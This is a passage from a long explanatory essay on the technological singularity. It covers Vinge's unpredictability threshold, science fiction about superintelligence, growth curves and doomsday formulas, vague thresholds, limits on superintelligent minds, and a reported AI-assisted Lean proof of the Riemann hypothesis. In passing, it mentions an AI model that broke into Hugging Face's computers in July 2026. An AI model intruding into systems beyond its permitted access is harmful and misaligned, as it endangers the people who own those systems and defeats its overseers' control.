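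The distinction seems sound, but it replaces the original threshold with a more demanding one. The future would have to be one that people could not understand even when someone explained it, rather than just one they could not foresee, which points to strong superhumanity. Nobody knows whether a mind could surpass ours by as much as ours surpass a goldfish's. Unlike goldfish, we have language and writing, and can divide a hard explanation among many people over many years. Perhaps this makes us able to follow anything in small enough pieces, or perhaps we overestimate what language lets us understand. Vinge offered no proof, and wrote of the period just after the Singularity, "I have only analogies to point to".

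A more modest reply doesn't rely on the goldfish comparison. The farmer couldn't see seven centuries ahead, but he could predict his grandson's working life rather well. Vinge thought that developments people used to expect in a million years, if ever, would probably happen within the next century. A forecaster in that world might be unable to predict her own working life. This is a large and unwelcome change, but one of degree, because some part of the future was always unpredictable and the change only brings that part closer. Anyone arguing for a threshold in the proper sense, where behaviour changes in kind, has to rely on the goldfish comparison.

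### What an author can write

Vinge encountered this limit as a young writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose brain has a direct link to a computer. He never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human with such a link, but *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces a passage in which he recalls trying something similar. John W. Campbell, the magazine editor who had published "Bookworm, Run!", rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

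Arbital uses the name Vinge's Law for the general rule that a fictional character can't be smarter than its author. Authors can get around it by spending a week on a reply that the character gives in a second, which is enough to imitate a mind like ours that runs fast. A mystery writer also knows who did it before the detective does. But an author can't supply a chain of thought that no human could have had.

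On this view, if a story sets out an AI's thoughts in full and the reader can follow them, that is some evidence that the AI has not passed the limit for people like the reader. Williams explains Prime Intellect's reasoning step by step, including its idea of extending itself, which any engineer in the room could have had. Samantha, in *her*, is a better candidate for having passed the limit, because she struggles to tell Theodore where she is going and the film never shows it.

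The evidence is weak, though. Audiences don't conclude from a Hollywood epic that the ancient Romans spoke English, and they may likewise treat an AI's readable thoughts as a translation that the author had to make. The AI's speech is even weaker evidence than its thoughts, since people use short words to dogs and a superhuman machine might talk to us the same way. It is stronger evidence if other characters keep correctly predicting what the AI will do and how, because that is a fact about the machine's relation to people in the story and depends less on the limits of prose.

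Vinge found several ways to write about the future without describing such a mind. In his 1983 column, as quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he says that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, to set progress back enough that the world stays intelligible. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), he leaves the event out. The characters travel into the far future inside "bobbles", impenetrable spheres in which no time passes, and come out to find the Earth empty. Some think humanity turned into something greater, and others suspect an attack. Even those who left last, with the best technology, can't say what happened. A detective among them solves a murder, but Vinge never explains the disappearance.

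*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) changes the laws of nature instead. How intelligent a mind or machine can become depends on where it is in the galaxy. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where greatly superhuman machines can't work. The Beyond, farther out, has faster-than-light ships and smarter computers. Past that is the Transcend, where superhuman minds called Powers live. These Zones of Thought let Vinge fill the far future with people readers can understand.

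Vinge shows the Powers mostly through their effects. One of them leaves a plan in the mind of Pham Nuwen, a man it has used as its agent, before a rival destroys it. Pham carries out the plan without understanding it in advance. Readers can't follow the Power's reasoning either, but they see the plan stop the rival, much as a weak chess player sees Deep Blue win.

The edge of the Transcend is also a different sort of threshold from the one in Vinge's essay, because it doesn't depend on what observers can predict. A machine that crosses it outwards can become more intelligent, and it loses that ability if it comes back.

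## The view that there is no threshold to cross

Vinge had to change the laws of nature to give his galaxy a boundary that is in the same place for everyone. Our universe may have no such boundary. Boris takes roughly this position in *Accelerando* when he accepts that minds can run on computers but calls the singularity nonsense. If he is right, an author can write a story in which an AI crosses the singularity, but no real AI could do it, just as no real ship could sail over the edge of the world.

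People give two independent arguments that there is no threshold to cross. Some say that progress is smooth, so no moment differs in kind from the one before it. Others say that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so it can't have a critical value.

### The same curve from every point

Suppose some measure of AI doubles every year, so that after t years it equals 2^t. If someone starts counting s years later, then t years after her start the measure equals 2^(t+s), or 2^s × 2^t. This is the original curve multiplied by a constant. If she also measures in units 2^s times as large, she gets the original curve exactly, so she can't tell from its shape when she started.

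A graph makes this harder to see. If she plots the ten years to 2026 with the present value at the top of the page, last year's value is halfway up, the value from two years ago is a quarter of the way up, and everything seven or more years old lies in the bottom hundredth. The line looks almost flat and then seems to turn upwards. But if she plots the ten years to 2036, she will draw the same picture with different labels, and the value for 2026 will be only a thousandth of the way up. People sometimes call this bend the "knee" of the curve. Its position depends on how she draws the graph, because halving the vertical scale moves the knee a year to the right. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the page is a doubling, the line is straight and has no knee.

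The neuroscientist Anil Seth made this point in August 2026 about claims that the singularity had arrived. He told Live Science that from anywhere on an exponential curve, things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". People would feel they were at a critical point at every date, so the feeling is poor evidence that they are at one. Seth also thinks we could identify the singularity only in hindsight. But on a pure exponential, hindsight wouldn't help either, because the past looks equally flat from everywhere.

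Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is a point on a steadily rising curve. He expected AI to reach human level around 2029 (Fortune, 2026) and placed the singularity sixteen years later. He picked 2045 because he thought the machine intelligence created in that year would be about a billion times as powerful as all the human intelligence of his own day. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. If the doublings took a year each, choosing a million instead of a billion would have put the singularity about ten years earlier on the same curve, and choosing a trillion would have put it about ten years later.

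His own curve is slightly more complicated because he expects the rate of growth to grow exponentially too. Each doubling is then shorter than the last, so someone could tell an early part of the curve from a late part by timing a doubling. But the doublings shorten gradually, there is no year in which the shortening begins, and the curve is finite in every year. Like a plain exponential, it gives no reason to place a threshold in 2045 rather than 2044.

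### A singularity without a jump

*The Gentle Singularity* (2025), the essay in which Altman wrote that we are past the event horizon, uses the word "singularity" for gradual change rather than a sudden jump. He says that "the singularity happens bit by bit", and that progress looks vertical when we look ahead and flat when we look back, although it is all "one smooth curve". As evidence, he asks readers to compare how a forecast of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how those five years actually felt. He also notes that people were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph and soon wondered when it would write a novel. He expects the 2030s to be wildly different in some ways, but thinks that people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

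The essay is not entirely consistent. A smooth exponential has no event horizon, so the curve alone isn't enough to support Altman's opening sentence. He also says that if AI lets people do a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month, the rate of progress will "obviously be quite different". A curve with that change might be smooth, but it would not be a single exponential.

An exponential has no special point because its percentage growth rate never changes, but a curve can be smooth even if its growth rate does change. In the growth law for self-sustaining improvement, for example, the curve for p = 1.5 has no corner before it reaches infinity. To show that there is no threshold, someone has to show that progress keeps to one percentage rate, or at least that no feedback will become strong enough to raise it, and a graph without sudden bends doesn't show either.

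The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that the calm so far is just "how exponentials work". He says that building a superintelligence would make the world strange, but being close to building one doesn't. He also thinks that Altman has set a low bar for continuity, since people plausibly loved their families and swam in lakes in 10,000 BCE. Altman's memory of 2020 seems weak evidence for a gentle future, because if the past always looks flat from an exponential, it will also look flat just before a disaster.

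### A curve that does have a date

Some growth formulas do give a specific date. The best-known example appeared in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", an article on world population by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published in *Science* in November 1960. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) repeats the title.

Von Foerster and his colleagues started from the way animal populations usually grow. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food as they multiply, so their growth slows and their numbers level off. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming its environment, and might grow faster as a result. The three of them fitted this idea to 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

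N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The quantity in brackets is the number of years left before the date. Its exponent is almost 1, so the formula is nearly the function 1/x from the start of this subject, with x as the time remaining. The population doubles whenever about half of the remaining time has passed. In the growth law, that corresponds to a p of about 2, like Tern's in *Twelve Weeks*.

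The formula fitted two thousand years of population estimates with a typical error of about 7 per cent. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used it with the figures available in his own time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

| Year | Population from the formula | Growth rate in the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
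| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 1.5% a year | 3 billion |
| 1993 | 5.5 billion | 2.9% a year | close to the formula |
| 2024 | 63 billion | 34% a year | 8 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 53% a year | a little over 8 billion |

The actual totals for 1960 and 2024 come from Grunge's *Why 2026 Will Be The End Of World, According To This Scientist* (2024). Accounts of the early 1990s differ slightly. IBTimes UK says that the population began to fall behind the formula around 1993, while the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says that it was still ahead in 1994. This difference could arise because the population was already slightly above the formula in 1960, as the table shows, and lost this lead gradually as the formula's growth rate rose and the real one did not.

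The formula did well for a surprisingly long time. According to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern found that it beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. Yet the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates the peak in the population's growth rate to the early 1960s, only a few years after von Foerster's article appeared. The mechanism had therefore stopped working about thirty years before this was visible in the totals, and someone who checked only the size of the population in 1990 would have thought it was still growing toward infinity.

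13 November 2026 passed without incident. That proves little by itself, because the fit gave the date only to within five and a half years either way. But by 2024 the real population was already about twenty years behind the formula, which reaches 8 billion in 2003. UA.News mistakenly calls the growth in the model exponential; an exponential curve does not become infinite at any finite date, so it would not have predicted a doomsday.

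Time (1960) reported that von Foerster was using the equation to make a point, and didn't really believe people would multiply until they filled the universe. He wanted families to have a little over two children on average, so that the population would stop growing. An hour before the date when it makes the population infinite, his formula leaves each person a patch of land about 30 centimetres square, so it must stop describing the world some time before then. It stopped when people had fewer children. UA.News puts today's fertility rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level.

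The singularity was a feature of the formula, and the world stopped following that formula. This is good evidence against treating a date derived from an equation as the date of a historical event. It is weaker evidence that nothing dramatic happens along the way, because a process can leave its curve late as well as early. The growth formula for a nuclear chain reaction also stops applying after a moment, when the bomb's fuel has blown itself apart, but by then the reaction has released enough energy to destroy a city.

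Ship sizes also stopped following a growth curve for reasons that were not in its formula. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the largest battleships of the Royal Navy grew along a curve that pointed to infinite size in the late 1860s. About a decade before that date, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners could not fill its holds, and it ran at a loss for years and ended up laying telegraph cable. By many measures, no larger ship appeared for about forty years.

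### The world economy

The same kind of curve appears in economic history. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) studies the growth of human society over many millennia using gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. An exponential fits these figures badly because the economy has doubled faster and faster over the long run. A model that fits them reaches infinity in finite time. Under this model, there is an even chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043.

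Roodman finds the infinity implausible but doesn't think this alone discredits the model. In a more technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he notes that if the model includes natural resources as something that economic activity changes, the infinities go away and explosion can lead to implosion. He concludes that the economy tends in the long run towards instability rather than the steady growth that rich countries have known for the last century or so, and that the range of credible futures is wide.

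That steady growth is the best evidence for the smooth view. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although world output accelerated over the last 10,000. He explains both trends with one feedback loop. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke during the demographic transition, when richer people began to have smaller families and extra output stopped producing extra people. Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, gives a similar explanation and suggests that AI might restore the loop by letting people turn money into researchers.

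If this explanation is right, history contains a change of the kind that the smooth view rules out, though in the opposite direction. Population growth was above the critical value for centuries, with a p of about 2. Since the early 1960s the growth rate has fallen as the population has risen, so p is now below 1. No one can say exactly when the feedback, which had lasted for two thousand years, became too weak to sustain acceleration.

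### Adults, infants and heaps

Many changes have no exact date. Adults differ from infants in almost every way that matters, yet adulthood has no exact first moment. Many countries set the legal line at the eighteenth birthday because courts and election officials need a definite date, even though a person's judgement doesn't change overnight. Kurzweil's billionfold increase is much the same kind of marker, a convenient line drawn across a gradual change.

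The absence of a special day therefore isn't enough to establish the smooth view. Its inference from "no day made the difference" to "no crossing took place" has the same form as the ancient paradox of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and if something isn't a heap, adding a single grain won't make it one. Applying this rule 999,999 times leads to the conclusion that a million grains are not a heap either. By the same reasoning, no infant ever grows up, because one more second never turns a child into an adult. Something must be wrong with the reasoning, although philosophers disagree about what.

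Suppose a machine improves slightly every day for thirty years, going from doing none of a laboratory's AI research to doing all of it. Did it cross from assistant to researcher, and if so, did it cross on a particular day, such as 9 March 2041?

Epistemicists hold that vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover. On this view, a precise number of grains makes a heap, and the machine became a researcher on a precise day, though we can't know whether that day was 9 March. In fiction, on Lewis's account, the narrator tells the story as known fact. If nobody can know the exact day of a gradual crossing, a narrator who gives one must either be describing a sudden change or claiming more than anyone in that world could know.

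Supervaluationists say that our use of a vague word leaves many acceptable places to draw the line. They count a sentence as true if it is true for every acceptable line. On this view, the machine did cross at some time in the thirty years, since every acceptable line falls within that period. But "it crossed on 9 March 2041" is true for a few lines and false for the rest, so it is neither true nor false, much like the claim that Holmes has an odd number of hairs.

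On a degree theory, truth comes in degrees. "The machine is a researcher" might be 0.2 true in 2035 and 0.7 true in 2045, so the crossing is as gradual as the machine's improvement. This is the closest match to Altman's "bit by bit". The usual objection is that there must still be a first day on which the sentence is completely true, which brings back an exact boundary.

Contextualists think the line moves with the standards of the people talking. Seth describes something like this in the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. He says it has been a moving benchmark because what it takes to convince us changes. On the contextualist view, people may keep moving the line further away as they get used to new machines, so a crossing that someone in 1990 would have recognised at once might never seem to arrive.

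None of these accounts implies that the machine never crossed. The Week reports that Gary Marcus doubts there will be a "single magic moment". Even if he is right, there could still be a time before the crossing and a time after it.

Allowing the threshold to be vague doesn't fully answer the objection, though. Childhood ends because people stop growing, and they change comparatively little during adulthood, whereas a pure exponential never levels off. If AI doubled every year forever, it would grow by a factor of about a million between 2025 and 2045, and by the same factor between 2045 and 2065 and between 2065 and 2085. The curve alone would give us no reason to place the singularity in one of these periods rather than another.

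### Where a smooth curve meets a fixed line

Research on past technology suggests what that something could be. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to lead, looked for sudden jumps in progress and measured each one in years. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, until a new invention took it to 800. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is worth 95 years.

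Among 38 trends, the group found ten events that clearly put some trend more than a century ahead. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump. On average, these jumps supplied 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so a third is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. They also warn that much of the data is unreliable. Still, the results are evidence against the ideas that technology always advances smoothly and that famous inventions usually cause a jump. Penicillin, for example, produced no sudden break in the trend of syphilis deaths in the United States.

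Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. Grace lists several possible reasons, including new physics, an enormous budget and the fact that a chain reaction needs a critical mass. Critical mass is a threshold in the ordinary physical sense, so in this case the sudden jump in power came with a new kind of mechanism.

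The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a more useful case for AI, because the record for crossing the ocean jumped although no part of the technology did. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ocean crossings, but it could not fly anywhere near the 1,600 miles required. Aeroplanes gradually gained speed and range over the next sixteen years, while ships kept the record. In 1919 aeroplanes' range finally matched the width of the Atlantic, and the airmen Alcock and Brown crossed in about 16 hours, four times as fast as the best liner.

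A smooth curve can have a threshold if there is something fixed for it to reach. For aircraft range, 1,600 miles was a threshold because an aeroplane that could fly only 1,500 miles could not cross the ocean, even though the curve had no bend at that distance.

Human ability could be a threshold in the same way as the ocean. AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of progress in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. During roughly that period, as Mowshowitz recalls, people went from beating the programs to losing to them. For a while a person and a program together could still beat a program alone, but eventually the person added nothing. These changes happened while the ratings rose smoothly, because human players improved far more slowly than the programs did.

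The group's two AI trends are a small sample. The second was the share of images that programs labelled wrongly in an annual contest, where AlexNet made a celebrated advance in 2012. That advance also fell short of a ten-year jump, but there were only two earlier years to compare it with. Grace also reports a broader finding, which would matter more if it held up. Of the fifteen trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, fourteen had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be a sign that faster progress will follow. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check.

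### No single ladder

The comparison with the Atlantic only works if there is a single distance to cover. People and chess programs can be rated on the same scale, but there may be no such scale for intelligence in general. If there isn't, it makes no sense to ask when machines will pass us, whether they improve smoothly or in jumps.

Two University of Sydney professors, Riemer and Peter (2026), make this argument in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, which they wrote in July after Altman made that claim on a podcast. They say the word "surpass" assumes that human and artificial intelligence are similar. A person has a living body with needs, learns continuously by acting in the world, and forms goals because of those needs. A language model has none of this, but has trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. It will outperform nearly all of us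 at drafting a contract, yet fail at things any child can do. They say the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute", because there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are both climbing.

The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) made a similar argument from biology. He describes a circular family tree with the earliest life at the centre and every living species on the rim, with people next to cockroaches, ferns and bacteria. All of them descend from lines that have reproduced without a break for about three billion years, so in his view none is more highly evolved than the rest. He thinks intelligence likewise consists of many kinds of thinking, each of which varies by degrees, with no overall order.

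Without a single scale of intelligence, whether a machine has passed a person can depend on how tasks are weighted. Suppose that a machine scores 9 at programming and 1 at housework, while a person scores 5 and 6. If both tasks count equally, the person is ahead by 5.5 to 5. If programming counts for 60 per cent, the machine is ahead by 5.8 to 5.4, although its abilities have not changed. Changing the weights could also move the date of a crossing in general intelligence by years, and we could not determine by experiment which weights were correct.

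Today's systems are uneven. Seth told Live Science that they are very good at tasks such as coding and mathematical proofs but much worse at common-sense reasoning. Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compares them to a brilliant, very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because the systems don't keep learning from experience as people do.

However, the argument from unevenness holds only as long as machines have the weaknesses it relies on. If the machine in the example improved its housework from 1 to 7, it would beat the person at both tasks and come out ahead whatever the weights. The definition of superintelligence also compares people and machines field by field, which doesn't require a ladder. Riemer and Peter show that people and present-day machines are hard to rank, but not that this will still be true when there are very few things left that only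 people can do.

Riemer and Peter could answer that human intelligence is inseparable from having a body and needs, so no set of tasks can capture it. That may be true, and it would be a good reason not to call a machine intelligent in the human sense. But then the claim is no longer about what machines can do, since a system with no needs of its own might still do everything on the list better than people.

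### A threshold on one task

A threshold could also be a level of performance at one task rather than a level of general intelligence. For example, people could tell that chess programs had surpassed the world champion without deciding whether the programs were more intelligent than he was.

For self-sustaining improvement, the task that matters is AI research. Altman's essay contains a measure of this kind when he talks about doing a decade's research in a year or a month, which compares rates of progress. Neither this measure nor feedback strength requires a scale of intelligence, so a laboratory could measure both without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

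The sceptic can reply that AI research also requires different skills, including writing code, choosing experiments, noticing when a result is too good to be true, and persuading a manager to pay for more chips. A system might be superhuman at writing code but poor at choosing experiments, so the problem of how much weight to give each skill would seem to return.

But here we can check the weights against the output of the research, because a weak skill matters as much as it slows the work. If the system writes perfect code for badly chosen experiments, the next model will be little better than the last. The housework example has no comparable check, so its weights are a matter of taste. Research output is still hard to measure, as the disagreements over r show, but a lack of good evidence doesn't mean there is nothing to measure.

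Another of Riemer and Peter's objections applies directly to AI research. A model's internal settings are fixed once its training ends, and the model that broke into the computers of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 was unchanged afterwards. Making a better model takes another training run, with specialist chips and data that people have prepared. Riemer and Peter accept that models now generate training data and write code for the systems around them, but say that every such improvement is part of a process that people start.

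They are right that no current model rewrites itself as it runs, but the threshold concerns the whole research process. A model that never changes can still help design its successor, just as a teacher can train better teachers without improving herself. It also doesn't matter much who starts the process. If a person presses a button once a month and AI does everything else, the feedback could be well above the critical value. People would keep it below that value only if their part of the work were slow enough to hold up the rest, or if they decided not to press the button.

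If the threshold is defined on one task, an AI could pass it and still be hopeless at almost everything else. This may be true of Tern in *Twelve Weeks*, since the narrator never mentions it doing anything except scheduling cranes and rewriting itself.

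## What a crossing would change in what a machine can do and know

Films and novels often suggest that a machine that has passed the singularity knows everything and can do anything. Prime Intellect makes one discovery in physics and is soon rewriting the universe. Will Caster starts out on a computer in one building and goes on to heal the sick and act through their bodies.

No definition of the singularity implies this. If AI research becomes self-sustaining, each generation of machines will be better than the last at research, and probably at many other things. What a machine can then do depends on how it is better and on what the task requires besides thinking.

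### Faster, more numerous and better minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any person or existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better, in a way that extra speed would not match. Speed and quality superintelligence are close to Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity, respectively.

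At a thousand times human speed, a machine would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. This would be a large advantage in writing software, where most of the work is thinking. In a chemistry laboratory the machine would mostly wait, because it could do 83 days' thinking during a two-hour reaction.

Copies help when a job can be divided into parts. Unlike a surgeon, a program can be copied, so a company can run a thousand copies of its best one and give each a different drug to investigate. Copies help less when every step depends on the one before. They also share the original's mistakes, so if it misread an important paper, all thousand copies will have too.

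Quality is the hardest of the three forms to describe, since nobody can give an example of a thought that no human could have. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100,000 is a small illustration. A fast adder makes 99,999 additions. Someone who notices that 1 + 100,000, 2 + 99,999 and so on all make 100,001 needs only one multiplication, 50,000 × 100,001. Bostrom suggests that people may lack whole mental abilities, much as other animals lack complex language. He also thinks that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two. If so, the differences between them would matter most in the early years.

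### Work that cannot be hurried

Suppose a drug project takes ten years, nine of them spent on thinking and one on experiments that nobody can hurry, such as waiting to see whether patients recover. The table shows how long the project would take with faster thinking.

| Speed of thinking | Project with one year of experiments | Project with six months of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
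| 1,000 times human | 1 year and 3 days | 6 months and 3 days |
| 1,000,000 times human | 1 year and 5 minutes | 6 months and 5 minutes |

If thinking takes 90% of a project's time, making it 1,000 times faster speeds up the whole project by 1/(0.1 + 0.9/1,000), or about 9.9 times. Even faster thinking can't push the speedup past 10, because the other 10% of the work takes as long as before. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and it is also why experiments could hold up AI research itself.

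The other forms of superintelligence can raise this limit. Many copies could run experiments side by side if they had enough laboratories, and a better mind might need fewer experiments. Once thinking is 1,000 times faster, speeding it up further can save only three days, but halving the number of experiments through better design saves six months.

### Limits that intelligence does not remove

Some limits would remain however good the machine's thinking became. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose someone claims that a program called Oracle can do this. We can then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program as input and uses Oracle to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text. Contrary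 runs for ever if Oracle predicts that the program would stop, and stops if Oracle predicts that it would run for ever. When we give Contrary its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Oracle predicts, so Oracle is wrong.

The proof assumes nothing about how Oracle works, so it applies to a superintelligent program too. It rules out only a method that works in every case, so a clever machine could still settle a great many cases.

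Other problems can be solved, but the solution takes too long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Mathematicians have proved that the shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves. Each extra disc therefore roughly doubles the work, and even a more intelligent machine couldn't solve the puzzle in fewer moves.

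Physics limits how quickly any machine could make the moves, because a system's energy limits how many distinct steps it can take each second. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer that turned its entire mass into energy for computing could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. At one move per operation, this computer would finish a tower of 168 discs in less than a second. It would need about 94 years for 200 discs and millions of times the present age of the universe for 250.

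A clever machine can sometimes avoid such a limit by answering a slightly different question. A formula gives the trillionth move in the Tower of Hanoi, so a machine can find that move without making the others. Nobody knows whether any fast method always finds the best schedule for a port's cranes, but Tern's employers would probably be happy with a very good schedule.

Chaotic systems set another kind of limit, because small errors in measuring them grow quickly. Jeffrey Heninger worked through an example for AI Impacts in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). Paths that start close together spread apart when the ball hits a round bumper. If each bounce multiplies an error by five, an error the width of an atom grows to about the width of the ball in twelve bounces. A measurement a million times finer would add only eight or nine more bounces, and quantum mechanics doesn't allow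 measurements much finer than that.

Good pinball players keep the ball in play for a long time without predicting its path twelve bounces ahead, because they can correct that path whenever the ball returns to the flippers. Similarly, a machine that couldn't forecast the weather three months ahead might still manage a flood very well by watching the river and adjusting the gates.

### How much a machine can learn from little data

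If someone tosses a coin inside a closed box, a superintelligence outside has the same even chance of guessing the result as anyone else. It would have to observe the world to learn about it, but people disagree about how much observation it would need.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects the need for observation to slow machines down. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task and what else the task requires, such as data or time for events in the outside world. Particle physicists, for instance, are already very clever and mainly lack data from larger accelerators. Amodei still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up much like the one in the drug example. He also thinks AI would gradually get around some of the obstacles, for example by inventing better experiments.

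Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that a strong mind needs very little data. Its characters, on average much cleverer than we are, discover that a pattern of flashing stars is a message. Their world is a simulation run by slower beings in a universe with different physical laws. Years pass between frames of the message, and the characters use that time to work out a great deal about the outer universe from only a few frames. Yudkowsky adds that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

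He is right that people use only a fraction of the information they receive. Twenty yes-or-no observations can pick out one possibility from about a million, and a single video frame contains millions of bits. But those bits help to choose between theories only if the theories predict different ones. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton amount to about one part in a billion, or roughly a nanometre for an apple that falls a metre, which is too small for a webcam to record. The reasoner could think of general relativity, but it would need other observations to find out that the theory was true.

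The dispute is therefore mostly about how often existing data contain an answer that nobody has noticed. In Prime Intellect's world, physicists had misread their own experiments for decades. Nobody knows how often this happens in our world, and the rate probably differs a lot between fields.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics needs almost no observation, so faster or better thinking could have a large effect in it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in the subject.

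The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. It holds that all of them, except a well-understood set called the trivial zeros, lie on a single line in the complex plane, where the real part is ½. The positions of the zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error at that point is no more than about 550, and it never grows much faster than the square root of the number. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis is true.

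Anthropic reported that Claude had failed an earlier request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, producing only a different result as a by-product. On 6 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regarded as a stepping stone. Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz describes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, starts with an idea from that announcement and ends on 16 November.

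Alpöge says he was trying to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified problem, and that he guided the work to a setting where they might work again. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea and admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

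The idea adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a similar problem about curves. To show that a curve has few points of some kind, he constructed a polynomial that equals zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial can have only a limited number of zeros, so there can't be many such points. Equalling zero "many times over" has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, so Claude proposed to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. The chain's length is about the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum up to a million would need roughly a thousand links.

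*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. First, the chains show that certain sums over primes stay below a ceiling, not much above the square root of x, throughout stretches of numbers as far out as one likes. Second, a zero of the zeta function to the right of the line would push the sums above that ceiling, so there is no such zero. Third, a symmetry of the function pairs every zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

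This division of credit comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to Mint (2026), he found the proof late on 15 November and asked Amodei whether he could announce it, because the company was about to list its shares. He published the day after the shares began trading, and rejects the cynical explanation of the timing. None of this affects whether the proof is correct, and other people could check it without trusting him.

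### How people checked it

Alpöge released a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms, whether a person or a machine wrote the code.

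Eight days earlier, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, had warned that AI-generated Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it. The Lean and Mathlib communities applied its four criteria and published the results on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

- The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge used the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had already examined.
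- The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- It has to prove that statement and not a subtly altered one. Two separate tools compared them and found them identical.
- The proof has to be valid. Several kernels accepted it, working from an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo of all 175,187 files found that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The files also prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

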